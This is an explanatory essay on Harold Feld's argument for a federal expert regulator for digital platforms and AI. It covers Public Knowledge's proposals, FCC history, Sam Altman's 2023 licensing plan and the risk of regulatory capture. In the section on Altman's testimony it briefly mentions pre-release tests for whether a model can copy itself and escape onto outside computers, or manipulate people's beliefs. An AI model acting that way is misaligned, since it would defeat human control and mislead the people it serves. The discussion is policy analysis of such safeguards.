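# Harold Feld's case for a federal AI regulator

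## Who is Harold Feld, and what did they propose before generative AI?

Harold Feld is an American communications lawyer who wants the US Congress to put artificial intelligence under a federal agency with its own specialist staff and the power to write binding rules. Feld first made this argument about digital platforms such as Facebook, Google and Amazon in *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (Feld, 2019), and most of the reasoning is in that work on platforms. Feld applied it to AI in a few blog posts in the summer of 2023.

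Feld is senior vice president at Public Knowledge, a non-profit group in Washington that has campaigned for two decades for free expression, an open internet and affordable communications. Much of Feld's work concerns the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, broadcasters and cable operators. Feld has also served as a consumer and privacy advocate on an advisory subcommittee for the national emergency alert system. Since December 2003 Feld has written a column, Tales of the Sausage Factory, on the group blog Wetmachine. In an anniversary post there (2023), Feld described the column as the "201" version of policy, for readers who already care about a subject and want something between a one-page summary and a research paper. Feld wrote more than 100 posts a year between 2006 and 2009, and about six a year by 2023.

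### What an expert agency does

An expert agency is a government body with specialist staff that Congress empowers to make and enforce rules in one field. Congress usually gives the agency a broad command. The Communications Act, for example, forbids "unjust or unreasonable" telephone rates and practices. Through a process called rulemaking, the FCC issues rules that specify which rates and practices those are. It then checks whether companies obey the rules and changes them when the industry changes.

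Congress can instead write detailed rules into a statute, but those rules then stay fixed until Congress changes them. Feld's example is cable television. Congress lifted price controls from cable systems that faced "effective competition," which it defined as two comparable providers covering at least half of the area and at least 15 percent of households subscribing to a rival. Nearly every cable system in the country met the test, and prices kept rising much faster than inflation. Feld grants that there are several explanations for those prices, but the test counted competitors without considering how hard it was for a new one to enter the market, and the FCC had no authority to substitute a better test.

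Feld uses AT&T, the national telephone monopoly for most of the twentieth century, to illustrate a different limitation of antitrust suits. The Justice Department sued AT&T several times before the 1982 break-up. Each time, its lawyers had to prove again that the company held monopoly power and had illegally abused it, then devise a remedy from the facts of that trial. The FCC, by contrast, began in a 1980 order to classify carriers as dominant or non-dominant based on market features such as barriers to entry and control of bottleneck facilities (equipment that rivals cannot do without), regardless of whether a carrier had gained its dominance lawfully. Once the FCC classified a carrier as dominant, the burden of proof shifted to the carrier, which faced stricter rules unless it could show that it no longer had market power. AT&T remained classified as dominant in long-distance service until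 1995.

A court judgment also binds only the parties to the case, while a rule binds every company in the field. Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal*, a set of questions and answers from 2024, gives this as one reason not to rely on antitrust alone. Feld adds that platforms reserve the right to change their terms of service at any moment, so a platform that loses a case can adjust its terms slightly, and the litigation starts over.

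The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a generalist agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law across most of the economy, mainly by bringing cases against "unfair or deceptive" practices. Congress gave it some power to make consumer protection rules, but through much more cumbersome procedures than the ones other agencies use. According to Feld's 2019 account, the FTC stopped trying to make such rules after a run of mostly unsuccessful attempts in the 1970s and 1980s. Feld blames this for its long struggle with online privacy, where it had to proceed case by case and sometimes trace a specific harm to a specific breach.

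Feld acknowledges that the FCC's own record is mixed. It delayed television in a way that protected radio stations, and before 1984 its cable rules kept cable operators from competing directly with broadcasters. The Justice Department, not the FCC, broke up AT&T. For most of the century, the FCC had put a stable network and universal service ahead of competition. Feld concludes that antitrust enforcers should keep their full powers alongside any new agency. A sceptic could take the same history as evidence that a specialist agency is poorly suited to promoting competition.

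### The Digital Platform Act

The Information Trust Exchange Governing Association reported in May 2019 that Feld's book had come out on 8 May with a foreword by Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman. Several of its main ideas had appeared on Wetmachine in July 2018, in a series of posts on what a platform is and how to measure its power. Feld presented the book as a way to get to comprehensive legislation rather than as a draft bill, and said in a statement Public Knowledge released with the book that such legislation was still years away.

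A regulator for one sector needs a definition of that sector. Feld defines a digital platform as a service that people reach over the internet and that brings together two or more groups of users, at least one of them open to the general public. Members of the public must be able to post, sell or deal with one another on it, not just passively consume. The service must also have strong network effects, meaning that each new user makes it more valuable to the others.

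Feld defines "strong" using three rules of thumb named after pioneers of radio and computing. If a network has *n* members, its value grows in proportion to *n* in a Sarnoff network (a broadcaster and its audience), to *n*² in a Metcalfe network (where any two members can connect), and to 2ⁿ in a Reed network (where members can form groups of any size). Feld counts only Metcalfe and Reed networks as platforms. Going from 10 members to 20 doubles the value under Sarnoff's rule, quadruples it under Metcalfe's and multiplies it by 1,024 under Reed's. The last figure should not be taken literally, but it illustrates why Feld expects the largest platform to pull users away from its rivals.

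The definition therefore covers YouTube and Amazon but not Netflix, because Netflix makes or licenses programmes and sells them to viewers, much as the cable channel HBO does. It is less clear whether the definition covers a company that sells access to a chatbot. People reach the service over the internet, but they mostly interact with the system rather than with each other, and one subscriber gains little directly when another signs up. An AI regulator therefore needs some justification beyond the 2019 definition. Public Knowledge addressed this problem in 2024 by treating AI as "both a tool and a digital platform".

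Feld argues that platforms need their own regulator because they reach customers over networks that other companies built, so they can grow very quickly at low cost, and network effects then protect whoever grew first. Feld also rejects the common legal objection that government may single out an industry only if it is a natural monopoly or a public utility. In *Munn v. Illinois*, the 1876 case Feld cites, the Supreme Court let Illinois regulate grain elevators, then a new technology, as businesses "affected with the public interest". The case is an imperfect fit, since the nine elevator firms routinely agreed on prices and the Court called them a virtual monopoly. Feld's later examples are better because both industries had competing firms. Congress created the Food and Drug Administration because people feared impure food and medicines, and the Securities and Exchange Commission because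 of the practices behind the crash of 1929.

Defenders of the FTC can reply that "platform" describes a business model, not a sector, so the FTC needs a specialized division and there is no need for a new agency. Feld answers that the problems extend well beyond commerce. The FTC has no experience with online harassment, political disinformation or emergency communications, and it acts after the fact, while Feld wants rules set in advance. His answer depends on making one agency responsible for all of these problems. Someone who wanted only more competition among platforms would have much less reason to prefer a new agency to the FTC.

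Feld's proposed agency could require platforms to let users take their data elsewhere, to open their software interfaces to rivals, and to stop favouring their own affiliated services. It could limit mergers, force a company to run two lines of business separately and, as a last resort, break the company up. Many of these tools would apply only to dominant platforms, which Feld would identify by the "cost of exclusion", meaning how much a business or a person loses by being shut out. Consumer protection would cover platforms of every size, and the agency could define unfair practices by rule without first proving a specific injury. Feld expected courts to defer to the agency's judgment on such rules under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2024. Feld called the book's recommendations on speech "particularly tentative".

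Feld advised Congress to write the law before choosing whether to expand the FTC, expand the FCC or create a new agency. In the book, Feld leaned towards a new agency as "in many ways" the cleanest solution, because the FCC might favour the telephone and cable networks it already knew. By 2024 Public Knowledge was asking for a new agency outright. Feld was firmer about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law or by a federal agency's valid rule. Feld argued that it should never be the default, and that whoever wants it should have to show that it serves the public.

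### The starfish problem

In 2019 the more popular remedy was to break up the largest platforms. Feld's objection takes its name from species of starfish whose pieces each grow into a new animal when the starfish is torn apart. After a breakup, each piece of a platform might dominate its own line of business, or the largest piece might regain the platform's old dominance because the forces that produced it would remain.

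Feld uses Facebook, which owns Instagram and WhatsApp, as an example of a breakup. If the three were separated, Facebook would still have about two billion users, Instagram would lead in photo-sharing, and WhatsApp would lead in messaging. They might compete, but Feld thinks it more likely that one would become dominant again, or that each would stay out of the others' markets to protect its own. Google is a harder case, because a separate YouTube would still be the dominant video site and nobody has a good way to split a search engine into competing parts.

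All of this is a forecast. The historical evidence is the break-up of AT&T, in which the court split off seven regional companies and barred them, for the time being, from long-distance service. The FCC went on regulating what remained of AT&T. After the Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed the limits on the regional companies, they merged with one another and absorbed the long-distance carriers. Feld thinks the break-up worked for as long as regulators supported it. One telephone network is weak evidence for a general law that broken-up companies regenerate, and the book itself stresses that physical wires differ from software. But the AT&T case does support the narrower claim that a break-up needs continuing supervision, which is all Feld needs to argue for an agency. Feld would let the agency order break-ups, but only after trying milder measures. One such measure, forcing a company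 to run its businesses separately, would also show where a court or regulator could later divide it.

### Public Knowledge's first AI proposal

Public Knowledge had by then already published a separate proposal for AI, and it was much more modest. Ryan Clough, its general counsel, wrote the 2018 white paper *The Inevitability of AI Law & Policy*. Clough argued that AI was likelier to misjudge people with little power, who also have less recourse when it does. In its announcement Public Knowledge listed five jobs for a new federal authority:

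- helping existing regulators with AI problems that cut across their fields;
- protecting public values when government buys and uses AI;
- bringing AI practitioners into the civil service;
- finding gaps in the law;
- coordinating policy with other countries.

The list does not include making rules for companies, and Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines* reported that the paper proposed neither an overarching regulator nor sweeping rulemaking power. If a lender used a biased algorithm, Clough's authority could send experts to help the financial regulator, which would then use its own legal powers. Congress would have to create the authority, though a president could do part of the work by executive order. Axios noted two likely objections, that the authority would enlarge government and that politicians could skew its agenda. Public Knowledge replied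 that sharing experts would save money by sparing agencies duplicate work.

Five years later, the group asked for more in *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, McPherson and colleagues, 2023), which restated Clough's five functions for the White House science office and then called for an expert regulator "with rulemaking and enforcement authority". The regulator would go beyond coordination inside government, while existing agencies would continue to handle AI in their own fields. The group also claimed that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would welcome such a regulator; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already testified to Congress in favour of regulation.

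Feld is not among the listed authors, so the comments are evidence of Public Knowledge's position and not directly of his. But Garcia and colleagues gave Congress two options for AI, a new agency or a much larger remit for an existing one, and Feld's 2019 book had presented the same choice for platforms in almost identical words. Public Knowledge's 2023 proposal for AI was closer to Feld's platform regulator than to Clough's advisory body.

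### Feld's texts since 2019

Feld has written very little about AI regulation under their own name. The Wetmachine archive lists two posts on AI, both from the summer of 2023. It lists one post on any subject from 2024 and, as of November 2025, none from that year. The platform argument has a longer written record, including the article *From the Telegraph to Twitter*, which restated the case for a dedicated regulator. The table lists the dated texts that most directly address the idea of an agency.

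| Date | Text and venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, Roosevelt Institute and Public Knowledge | A law and a regulator for digital platforms |
| 8 July 2020 | "An Ounce of Preventive Regulation is Worth a Pound of Antitrust", Wetmachine | Applying telephone-style limits on the use of customer and competitor data to platforms |
| 12 October 2021 | "Yes, Facebook Wants a Digital Regulator. It's Still A Good Idea", Wetmachine | Facebook's support for a regulator |
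| 30 June 2023 | "AI Policy and the Uncanny Valley Freakout", Wetmachine | The policy panic over AI that imitates people |
| 17 July 2023 | "What is the FCC's Role in Artificial Intelligence?", Wetmachine | What an existing agency can do about AI |
| 2025 | Paper with Lisa Macpherson of Public Knowledge | The design of a digital platform regulator |

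## Why does Feld want a new agency for AI instead of a detailed statute?

Feld thinks that no statute could anticipate all the uses people will find for AI, and that the rules under discussion in 2023 suited only the kind of AI that had frightened the public. He made this argument in a post published on two sites on 30 June 2023. The Wetmachine version, *AI Policy and the Uncanny Valley Freakout*, opens more rudely than the calmer Public Knowledge version and describes "a full-blown irrational panic".

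### From alarm to ill-fitting rules

The "uncanny valley" is the unease people feel at something that looks almost but not quite human. Feld thinks ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E set off that unease across the country, and that Silicon Valley hype made it worse. The result was the "uncanny valley freakout", a sudden rush to regulate after years of indifference. Researchers and advocates had been warning about unregulated AI for a decade or more, so Feld welcomes the attention, but he doubts that panic produces good policy.

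Because chatbots and image generators had caused the panic, the rules people proposed focused on systems that learn from human work and imitate it. Feld mentions demands for more copyright protection over training data, and OpenAI's plan, which dealt mainly with AI that might equal or surpass people in general ability. Such proposals assumed that future systems would need huge datasets and vast computing resources, and therefore that their developers would be rich enough to pay for content and extensive safety testing.

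A lot of useful AI does not fit those assumptions. Feld calls it "insanely boring technical" (IBT) AI, meaning specialised systems that neither train on human creative work nor imitate people. These systems may use the same underlying technology as a chatbot, but Feld distinguishes them by their training data and outputs. A university laboratory can build some of them without a technology giant's budget. Rules written for chatbots might make that work too expensive. They might also miss the harms that IBT AI causes, which have little to do with imitation. Congress could exempt IBT AI from a chatbot law, which would avoid the added expense but would not address those harms.

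Feld concludes that drafting legislation for all possible uses of AI is "virtually impossible". Feld thinks general laws work well where legislators can draw a bright line, or where they can leave ordinary judges to develop the law over time. Feld argues that regulating AI requires people with technical knowledge who can weigh a system's benefits against its risks, respond when someone finds a harmful use for it, and handle unforeseen situations. Congress can still pass targeted laws for targeted problems, and Feld says it "should not hesitate to do so when appropriate".

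Other writers trust general law more than Feld does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, argues that the instinct to legislate for new technology more often than not goes further than is justified. It covers defamation by language models, liability for AI systems, and deepfakes, among other subjects. In some of those cases, the injured person knows about the injury and can go to court. Feld's examples of boring AI are harder for courts to address because the people harmed may never find out.

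### Three kinds of boring AI

Feld's first example is the wireless network. Temperature, humidity and sunlight slightly change the paths radio signals take as they bounce between a phone and a tower. A neural network can learn those patterns across millions of phones and use them to fit more traffic into the same radio spectrum. The extra capacity matters because demand keeps rising and regulators take years to free up new spectrum.

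A rule that made developers pay royalties on all training data would hinder this work for no good reason, since no artist or writer produced the data. The danger may be smaller than Feld suggests. US copyright law does not protect facts, so stronger copyright would probably not cover radio measurements, and Feld names no bill that would have imposed a wider royalty. Feld is more persuasive about the overlooked risks, which a copyright rule would not address. A system that predicts network traffic also reveals where people are. Someone could use the same analysis to work out how best to disrupt a network, or to infer activity on classified government networks from patterns in neighbouring frequencies.

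Feld wants universities and medical researchers to be able to build AI that analyses tumours, helps to develop drugs and fits treatments to individual patients, and fears that licensing and other rules designed for general-purpose, human-like systems would shut out "all but the largest companies". The main risk comes from the records used to train such systems. Hospitals hold more data on people with insurance, so a system may miss the differences in treatment by gender, ethnicity or life history that individualised medicine is supposed to detect.

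The medical example also shows that how human an AI seems is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A chatbot that checks patients in at reception may unsettle them but still be safe with proper oversight, while a statistical tool may lead to worse treatment for some patients without anyone noticing. Patients who don't know this has happened are unlikely to sue, so courts are unlikely to learn about the problem from them. Regulators should therefore look at each use. Feld would still require human oversight where AI replaces radiologists or diagnoses patients through a chatbot.

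Feld's third example is earth science, where AI can help forecast dangerous weather and the path of a wildfire. Small improvements in those forecasts can save lives. The risks are inaccurate results, poor access to the underlying data, and interference by people who want a particular answer for ideological reasons. Feld doesn't name a specific rule that would fit this field badly, but he implies that any rule that assumes a giant company would, because government agencies and university consortia do much of the research. A regulator of companies would also have the least to do in this example, because a government that wants better forecasts from its own scientists can set standards for them directly.

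The examples make a good case against a single rule for all AI, but a weaker case that Congress must leave the matter to an agency, since it could also pass several narrow laws. Feld would reply that narrow laws cover only the problems legislators already know about, and that during design, engineers can often easily prevent problems that are very hard to correct later.

### The argument from telephone networks

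Feld gave historical evidence for that claim two weeks later. On 13 July 2023 the FCC and the National Science Foundation held a workshop on AI in telecommunications, and Feld published the prepared remarks on Wetmachine as *What is the FCC's Role in Artificial Intelligence?* Feld argued that the FCC's job with AI was much the same as it had always been with new technology. The agency should encourage innovation without letting it disrupt networks that hundreds of millions of people rely on. It should make competing companies coordinate where necessary, sometimes by requiring them to share information, and treat privacy and protection from abuse as "design principles" to be settled while the tools are still being built. Feld called for optimism about AI but warned against "reckless cheerleading", and offered two cautionary stories.

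One of Feld's examples is location tracking. Emergency operators used to know where a caller was because the telephone stayed in one place. With mobile phones they no longer did, so, by Feld's account, the FCC required GPS in phones around 2007. An industry of phone apps later collected and sold people's locations. Feld says "no one thought about the privacy implications" because everyone in the room was thinking about ambulances and police cars. Having a few consumer advocates there might have changed the outcome.

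The FCC adopted its first rules on locating mobile callers in 1996, and for years it set accuracy targets without requiring GPS. The FCC (2005) told Congress that carriers could locate callers either through the network, to within 100 metres for 67 percent of calls, or through the handset, to within 50 metres for the same share. The FCC decided only later to move every carrier to the handset standard, according to Ford's *FCC to sunset network-based accuracy rules for 911 service*.

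Congress also addressed privacy in 1999, when it barred carriers from using a customer's call location without "express prior authorization". In 2000 the carriers' trade association asked the FCC to write rules explaining what that meant, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, also wanted the FCC to act. The FCC refused in 2002. The majority did not want to "artificially constrain the still-developing market for location-based services", according to RCR Wireless' *FCC turns down CTIA's location privacy request*. Copps dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*. Companies disagreed about whether the nearest cell tower counted as a customer's location, and Copps wanted the FCC to settle such questions before the industry invested in equipment that it might have to rebuild.

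This history supports Feld's view that regulators should act early, but it gives reason to doubt his confidence in agencies. The FCC had the expertise, a command from Congress and a request from the industry, and still chose to wait. Its legal authority was also limited, because the 1999 law dealt with carriers and rules under it would probably not have bound the app companies that Feld blames. A regulator with a wider remit might have covered both carriers and app companies.

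Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) recounts how the FCC moved in 2024 to penalise AT&T, Verizon and other carriers for their own handling of location data, after outsiders could get customers' locations from data companies that had contracts with the carriers. The penalties for AT&T and Verizon totalled more than $100 million. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's penalty process by 8 to 1, as AP's *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies* (2026) reported. The meaning of "location" was still in dispute. The petition described in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sprint Corp. v. FCC* (2026) concerns whether the law covers only the location of calls or also other information about where a phone is.

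Feld's other story is about "sunny day" outages, which are network failures with no storm or other outside cause. Internet technology let telephone companies divide their networks among many operators. This brought competition and new services, but no operator was responsible for keeping the whole network running. Feld says opponents of regulation kept the FCC from even studying the change until things had gone wrong.

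The FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014) describes one such failure. Just before midnight on 9 April, a coding error in software run by a company called Intrado caused a call-routing centre in Colorado to stop sending emergency calls to 81 call centres in seven states. More than 11 million people lost emergency service for up to six hours, and over 6,600 calls never got through. Intrado's alarms did not make the fault clear, and it took six hours to switch the traffic to its backup centre in Miami. In Washington State, the call centres dealt with another company, CenturyLink, which had hired Intrado and could not repair the fault itself. Intrado later suggested that its contracts prevented it from giving the FCC a full account.

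The FCC's staff concluded that engineers should have built basic safeguards into the network's initial design, which is almost exactly Feld's point. IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying* (2014) reported an FCC official's remark that three more outages that year involved newer emergency systems or the move to internet technology. But the FCC was more involved than Feld's remarks imply, since it already required companies to report major outages and to warn emergency call centres about them. Its staff also thought that the newer systems could be more reliable than the old ones if engineers built them well.

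### Does expert judgment require a new agency?

Both stories are about an agency that already existed, and Feld concluded at the workshop that the FCC should do its job. Feld said any policy on using AI to expand access to spectrum "must begin" with that. The June post calls for "an expert administrative agency" but doesn't say it has to be new. Someone could accept everything in both texts and conclude that Congress should give the existing regulators more engineers.

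That conclusion fits Feld's examples quite well. The FCC controls commercial access to spectrum, and the Food and Drug Administration already reviews medical devices, including diagnostic software. Such specialised tools mostly stay within one field, where a regulator already knows what can go wrong.

The case for a new body is stronger for general-purpose AI, including the chatbots that Feld thinks get too much attention. A company may sell the same model to a hospital, a bank and a telephone carrier, and no existing sector regulator oversees the model itself. In Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* (2025), for example, Feld argued that the FCC has no authority over AI as such, because AI is not a telecommunications service. Hiring more engineers would not give the FCC that authority, but Congress could extend the agency's powers instead of creating a new one.

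The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, rejected the idea of a single AI regulator after a Senate hearing in May 2023. Its analyst Hodan Omaar argued that one agency for all AI makes no more sense than one agency for all human decisions. The United States has separate regulators for consumer finance and healthcare because the harms in each are very different. Omaar also pointed out that the country never created an internet agency or required internet companies to get a licence from one, and that existing regulators adapted instead. Omaar wanted Congress to pass privacy and algorithmic accountability laws, give existing regulators more technical expertise, and have them write AI strategies for their own sectors.

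Omaar's point about sectors is close to Feld's point about boring AI. If medical AI and network AI need different rules, a single regulator could repeat the mistake of a single statute. Feld's two posts do not address this objection, but Feld's colleagues at Public Knowledge do in three documents from 2023, all of which would leave the sector regulators in place.

Charlotte Slaiman, Public Knowledge's competition policy director, wrote in *Submission for the Hearing Record*, a letter to the Senate subcommittee dated 16 May 2023, that existing agencies should already be enforcing the law against fraudulent or discriminatory AI products. A new authority would coordinate their work and supply expertise across the government. Slaiman wanted to put it inside the digital platform regulator that Feld had proposed in 2019.

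Garcia and colleagues gave the fullest version of the argument on 12 June, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. They proposed a "hybrid approach" that combined sector regulators with a central one, and noted that several sector regulators had already started work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, had confirmed that lenders must explain why they refuse credit, even when a complex algorithm made the decision. The central regulator would follow the technology as a whole and do the five jobs described in Clough's 2018 paper. Garcia and colleagues thought a general legal category such as "sensitive domains" would cover too much in some places and too little in others, so they preferred to let each regulator assess risk in context.

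They also disagreed with Omaar, who treated the internet as a successful precedent. They thought Congress's failure to act in time had let commercial surveillance, addictive design and monopoly take hold online, and they saw this as a reason to act earlier on AI.

The third document is the testimony that Lewis, Public Knowledge's president, gave to a Senate forum on 8 November. It has the closest link to Feld because Lewis thanked him and three other colleagues for their contributions, but it is still Lewis's testimony. Lewis warned against making "AI policy" where existing policy is good enough, and asked first for a comprehensive privacy law. In Lewis's view, a digital regulator would then help other agencies understand AI as they "apply their existing authority". It could also support audits, give researchers access to data and, where appropriate, protect developers from liability.

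These proposals answer the objection that one agency cannot know every field, because they do not require it to. But Garcia and colleagues' central regulator would have rulemaking power, so a company selling diagnostic software might have to satisfy both that regulator and the Food and Drug Administration. None of the three documents explains whose rule would prevail if the two disagreed. An advisory body would avoid this conflict, but it could not regulate a model developer that no sector regulator covers.

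After reviewing more than 1,400 comments, the NTIA took a position between the two camps, accepting most of the reasoning behind Public Knowledge's hybrid proposal but not the need for a new agency. Goodman (2024) quoted the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* and found that not every sector regulator had enough expertise in AI. Goodman also noted that even specialised systems could create risks across sectors if people used them in settings their designers had not intended. The government therefore needed a central capacity to support the other agencies, and perhaps to keep registers of high-risk systems and AI accidents. Goodman left open whether to put this capacity in "existing agencies or new bodies".

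Omaar also objected to the NTIA's plan. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar argued that American companies should hire AI developers and engineers instead of auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks would adapt faster than regulation. Garcia and colleagues, by contrast, had thought that audits and certificates would do little unless the government could enforce them, and that officials should help write the tests so that private companies could not skew them in their own favor.

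## What does Feld think of licensing, and of AI companies that ask to be regulated?

Feld wants an agency for AI but objects to the kind of licensing that AI companies were proposing in 2023. The two ideas were usually linked at the time because the most prominent plan for an AI agency included licensing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented that plan to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, about six weeks before Feld's "uncanny valley" post.

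### Altman's plan

In his opening statement, Altman said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. He was more definite when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. Altman wanted an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license, according to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Each model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit the results.

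Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the threshold for a licence would fall. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to build a model, although the figure would have to change, dropping as engineers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When pressed for examples, he suggested a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help create novel biological agents. Small companies, researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, would face lighter rules.

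Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could do in 2023. AGI means AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of work.

### The safety case for a licence

The best argument for Altman's plan is that some harm is irreversible. If a model can help someone design a new pathogen, a court can award damages only after the outbreak, and a rule about permitted uses will not stop a person who intends to break it. To prevent the outbreak, a government has to examine the model before the public can use it.

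Christina Montgomery of IBM told the senators that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Hirono replied that people can ask the same tool for a joke or for material for an election fraud, so a rule that sorts systems by use would be hard to apply to a general chatbot. A licence avoids this problem because it applies to the developer. It also gives the developer a strong reason to be careful, since the agency could put the company out of business.

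Supervision might also be fairly cheap. Altman expected only a few companies to build the most advanced models, and told Senator Cory Booker that there were benefits to having fewer companies to watch. An article in Lawfare describes how licences could apply at several stages. Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need another to train a powerful model there. A licence to release the model could also depend on how safely the company had trained it. Checks at the training stage matter if a model might escape before anyone decides to release it.

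### Feld's objection, applied to three systems

In a single sentence of the June 2023 post on Public Knowledge's site, Feld warns that licences designed for general, human-like AI would exclude all but the largest companies. He cites "the current proposals" as evidence but gives no testing cost or draft rule. Elsewhere in the post he criticises OpenAI's proposals for aiming mainly at "aligning, restraining, or forestalling" AGI or superintelligence. He mentions a recent Senate hearing but not Altman, and there is no known direct reply from him to Altman's testimony.

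The objection applies much more to some licences than to others. Suppose a university laboratory builds a model that analyses tumours. Under a licence for all AI, the laboratory might have to pay for tests of whether its model can manipulate people or copy itself. Those tests would not show whether the model works badly for patients who are missing from hospital records. Under Altman's plan, the laboratory would normally need no licence, because a model that reads scans can do neither of the things on his list.

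Drug development, which Feld also wants universities to pursue, is a harder case. A small model that designs useful molecules might also help someone design harmful ones, so it could meet Altman's test for biological agents even though a threshold based on computing would exempt it. Here the two views do conflict, because the laboratory may be unable to afford the licence and the safety argument for requiring one is strong.

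A model that fits more traffic into the radio spectrum would probably be exempt from licensing as well. A national carrier might train one large enough to cross a computing threshold without giving it any dangerous ability, which is a good reason to prefer Altman's other measure, the model's abilities. The risks Feld identifies in such a model, including exposing people's locations, require privacy and security rules, which a test for self-copying would not provide.

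Altman's licence is for frontier chatbots, the most capable ones. He thought that only later generations would need one, but he also told Senator Josh Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. By his own example, the chatbots of 2023 may already have been close to needing a licence. Feld's objection is weak here, because a company of OpenAI's size can pay for safety tests, and Feld's post doesn't rule out a licence for such systems alone.

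Feld also complains that the proposals assume future AI will need vast data and computing power. That is a fair criticism of a rule for all AI, but Altman's plan requires a licence only for developers with great computing power or capability, so it doesn't assume that all developers have either.

Feld could reply that the line Altman drew will move. Altman himself expected a computing threshold to fall over time, so a university could eventually need a licence. "Influence a person's beliefs" is also a very loose test that a modest chatbot might meet. Microsoft, which also favoured licensing, said it wanted to cover only a small number of very advanced models and conceded that defining them would be one of the first challenges, as Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) reported. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases open models, thought regulators needed to know exactly what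 they were measuring before they considered licences.

Licensing would create another barrier, which Feld's post does not discuss. A start-up would be exempt while its models were weak but would need a licence once it caught up with the leaders, so it would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival. Altman recognised part of this problem. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in front, and that rules only a large company could handle were a danger. But limiting the rules to the leaders would not remove the barrier for a company about to join them.

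In Public Knowledge's comments to the White House science office, Garcia and colleagues wanted to protect open-source AI because it lets a new company start from an existing model and skip the most expensive stage of training. The company then has less need for a special relationship with a cloud provider that may also be a competitor. A licence that stopped developers from publishing powerful models would remove that option. Public Knowledge had asked for an agency in its letter for Altman's hearing without mentioning licences, so its case for a regulator did not depend on them.

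### Why a company might ask for a regulator

Senator Dick Durbin called the hearing "historic" because he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Feld had seen something similar in May 2021, when Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice-president, wrote an article suggesting a new digital regulator and praising the FCC as a model. That October the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told the Senate that the company needed a specialised regulator. Feld explained why Facebook and one of its harshest critics were asking for the same thing in *Yes, Facebook Wants a Digital Regulator. It's Still A Good Idea*, published on Wetmachine.

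Feld thought Facebook called for regulation because it had known for years that regulation was coming and had decided to shape it instead of resisting it. The European Union had already proposed broad laws for platforms, and Britain had set up a specialised unit within its competition authority. Feld also suspected a tactical motive. Some of Facebook's critics wanted to break it up and feared that a regulator would get in the way. By endorsing a regulator, Facebook could play on that fear and turn its critics against an idea that might otherwise unite them. Feld noticed that Facebook called for regulation more loudly as the pressure for a break-up grew.

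Feld's precedent is AT&T, which agreed in 1910 to regulation by the Interstate Commerce Commission, an agency that mainly oversaw railways. In 1913 the company settled its first antitrust suit by making promises known as the Kingsbury Commitment, including a limited duty to connect with other telephone companies. Feld thinks these concessions let AT&T remain a lightly regulated monopoly for another 20 years. Congress then created the FCC, a much stronger regulator, and AT&T fought against it.

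AT&T welcomed a weak regulator and resisted a strong one, so a company's support for "regulation" is hard to judge without knowing which powers the company has in mind. This history doesn't show that a regulator is a bad idea whenever a company wants one, and Feld continued to support his own proposal.

He also insisted, as in the 2019 book, that antitrust enforcement must continue alongside regulation. Antitrust suits had restrained AT&T even after the FCC was created, and the FCC later helped carry out the break-up. Feld thought neither could replace the other. If a court separated Instagram from Facebook, both might still use algorithms that hold people's attention in harmful ways, because both would still profit from it.

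Feld has not applied this history to AI companies. The June 2023 post mentions that Google and Microsoft were inviting regulation, but he does not compare them with AT&T or Facebook. The comparison is an inference, though a natural one. Altman's three-part answer to Kennedy included licences, tests and audits, but no power to separate businesses or open them to rivals, both of which Feld wants for platforms. Altman did offer much more than AT&T had, including an agency that could shut his company down. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who testified beside him, said that Altman's fears seemed sincere. A sincere executive can still prefer rules that suit the company, so Congress would do better to examine the proposed powers than to guess at motives.

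Garcia and other colleagues of Feld were less wary of industry support, and cited the expected backing of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft in their case for a regulator. By Feld's 2021 reasoning, that backing should not count for or against the idea.

### Would the companies capture the agency?

Hawley doubted that any such agency would work, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus, who supported a new agency, named regulatory capture as one of the main dangers. He feared that the regulator would appear to act while its rules only kept small companies out.

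Soon after the hearing, the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group that takes no position of its own, published an essay that developed this criticism. It argues that capture is most likely where an agency makes rules for one industry, because the agency and the established companies both prefer to avoid disruption. Companies that help write the first rules can use them to raise their rivals' costs. The essay accepts that AI has a common core of technical knowledge but, like Omaar, would leave judgments about particular uses to the agencies that already know those fields. It warns that a single agency covering every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

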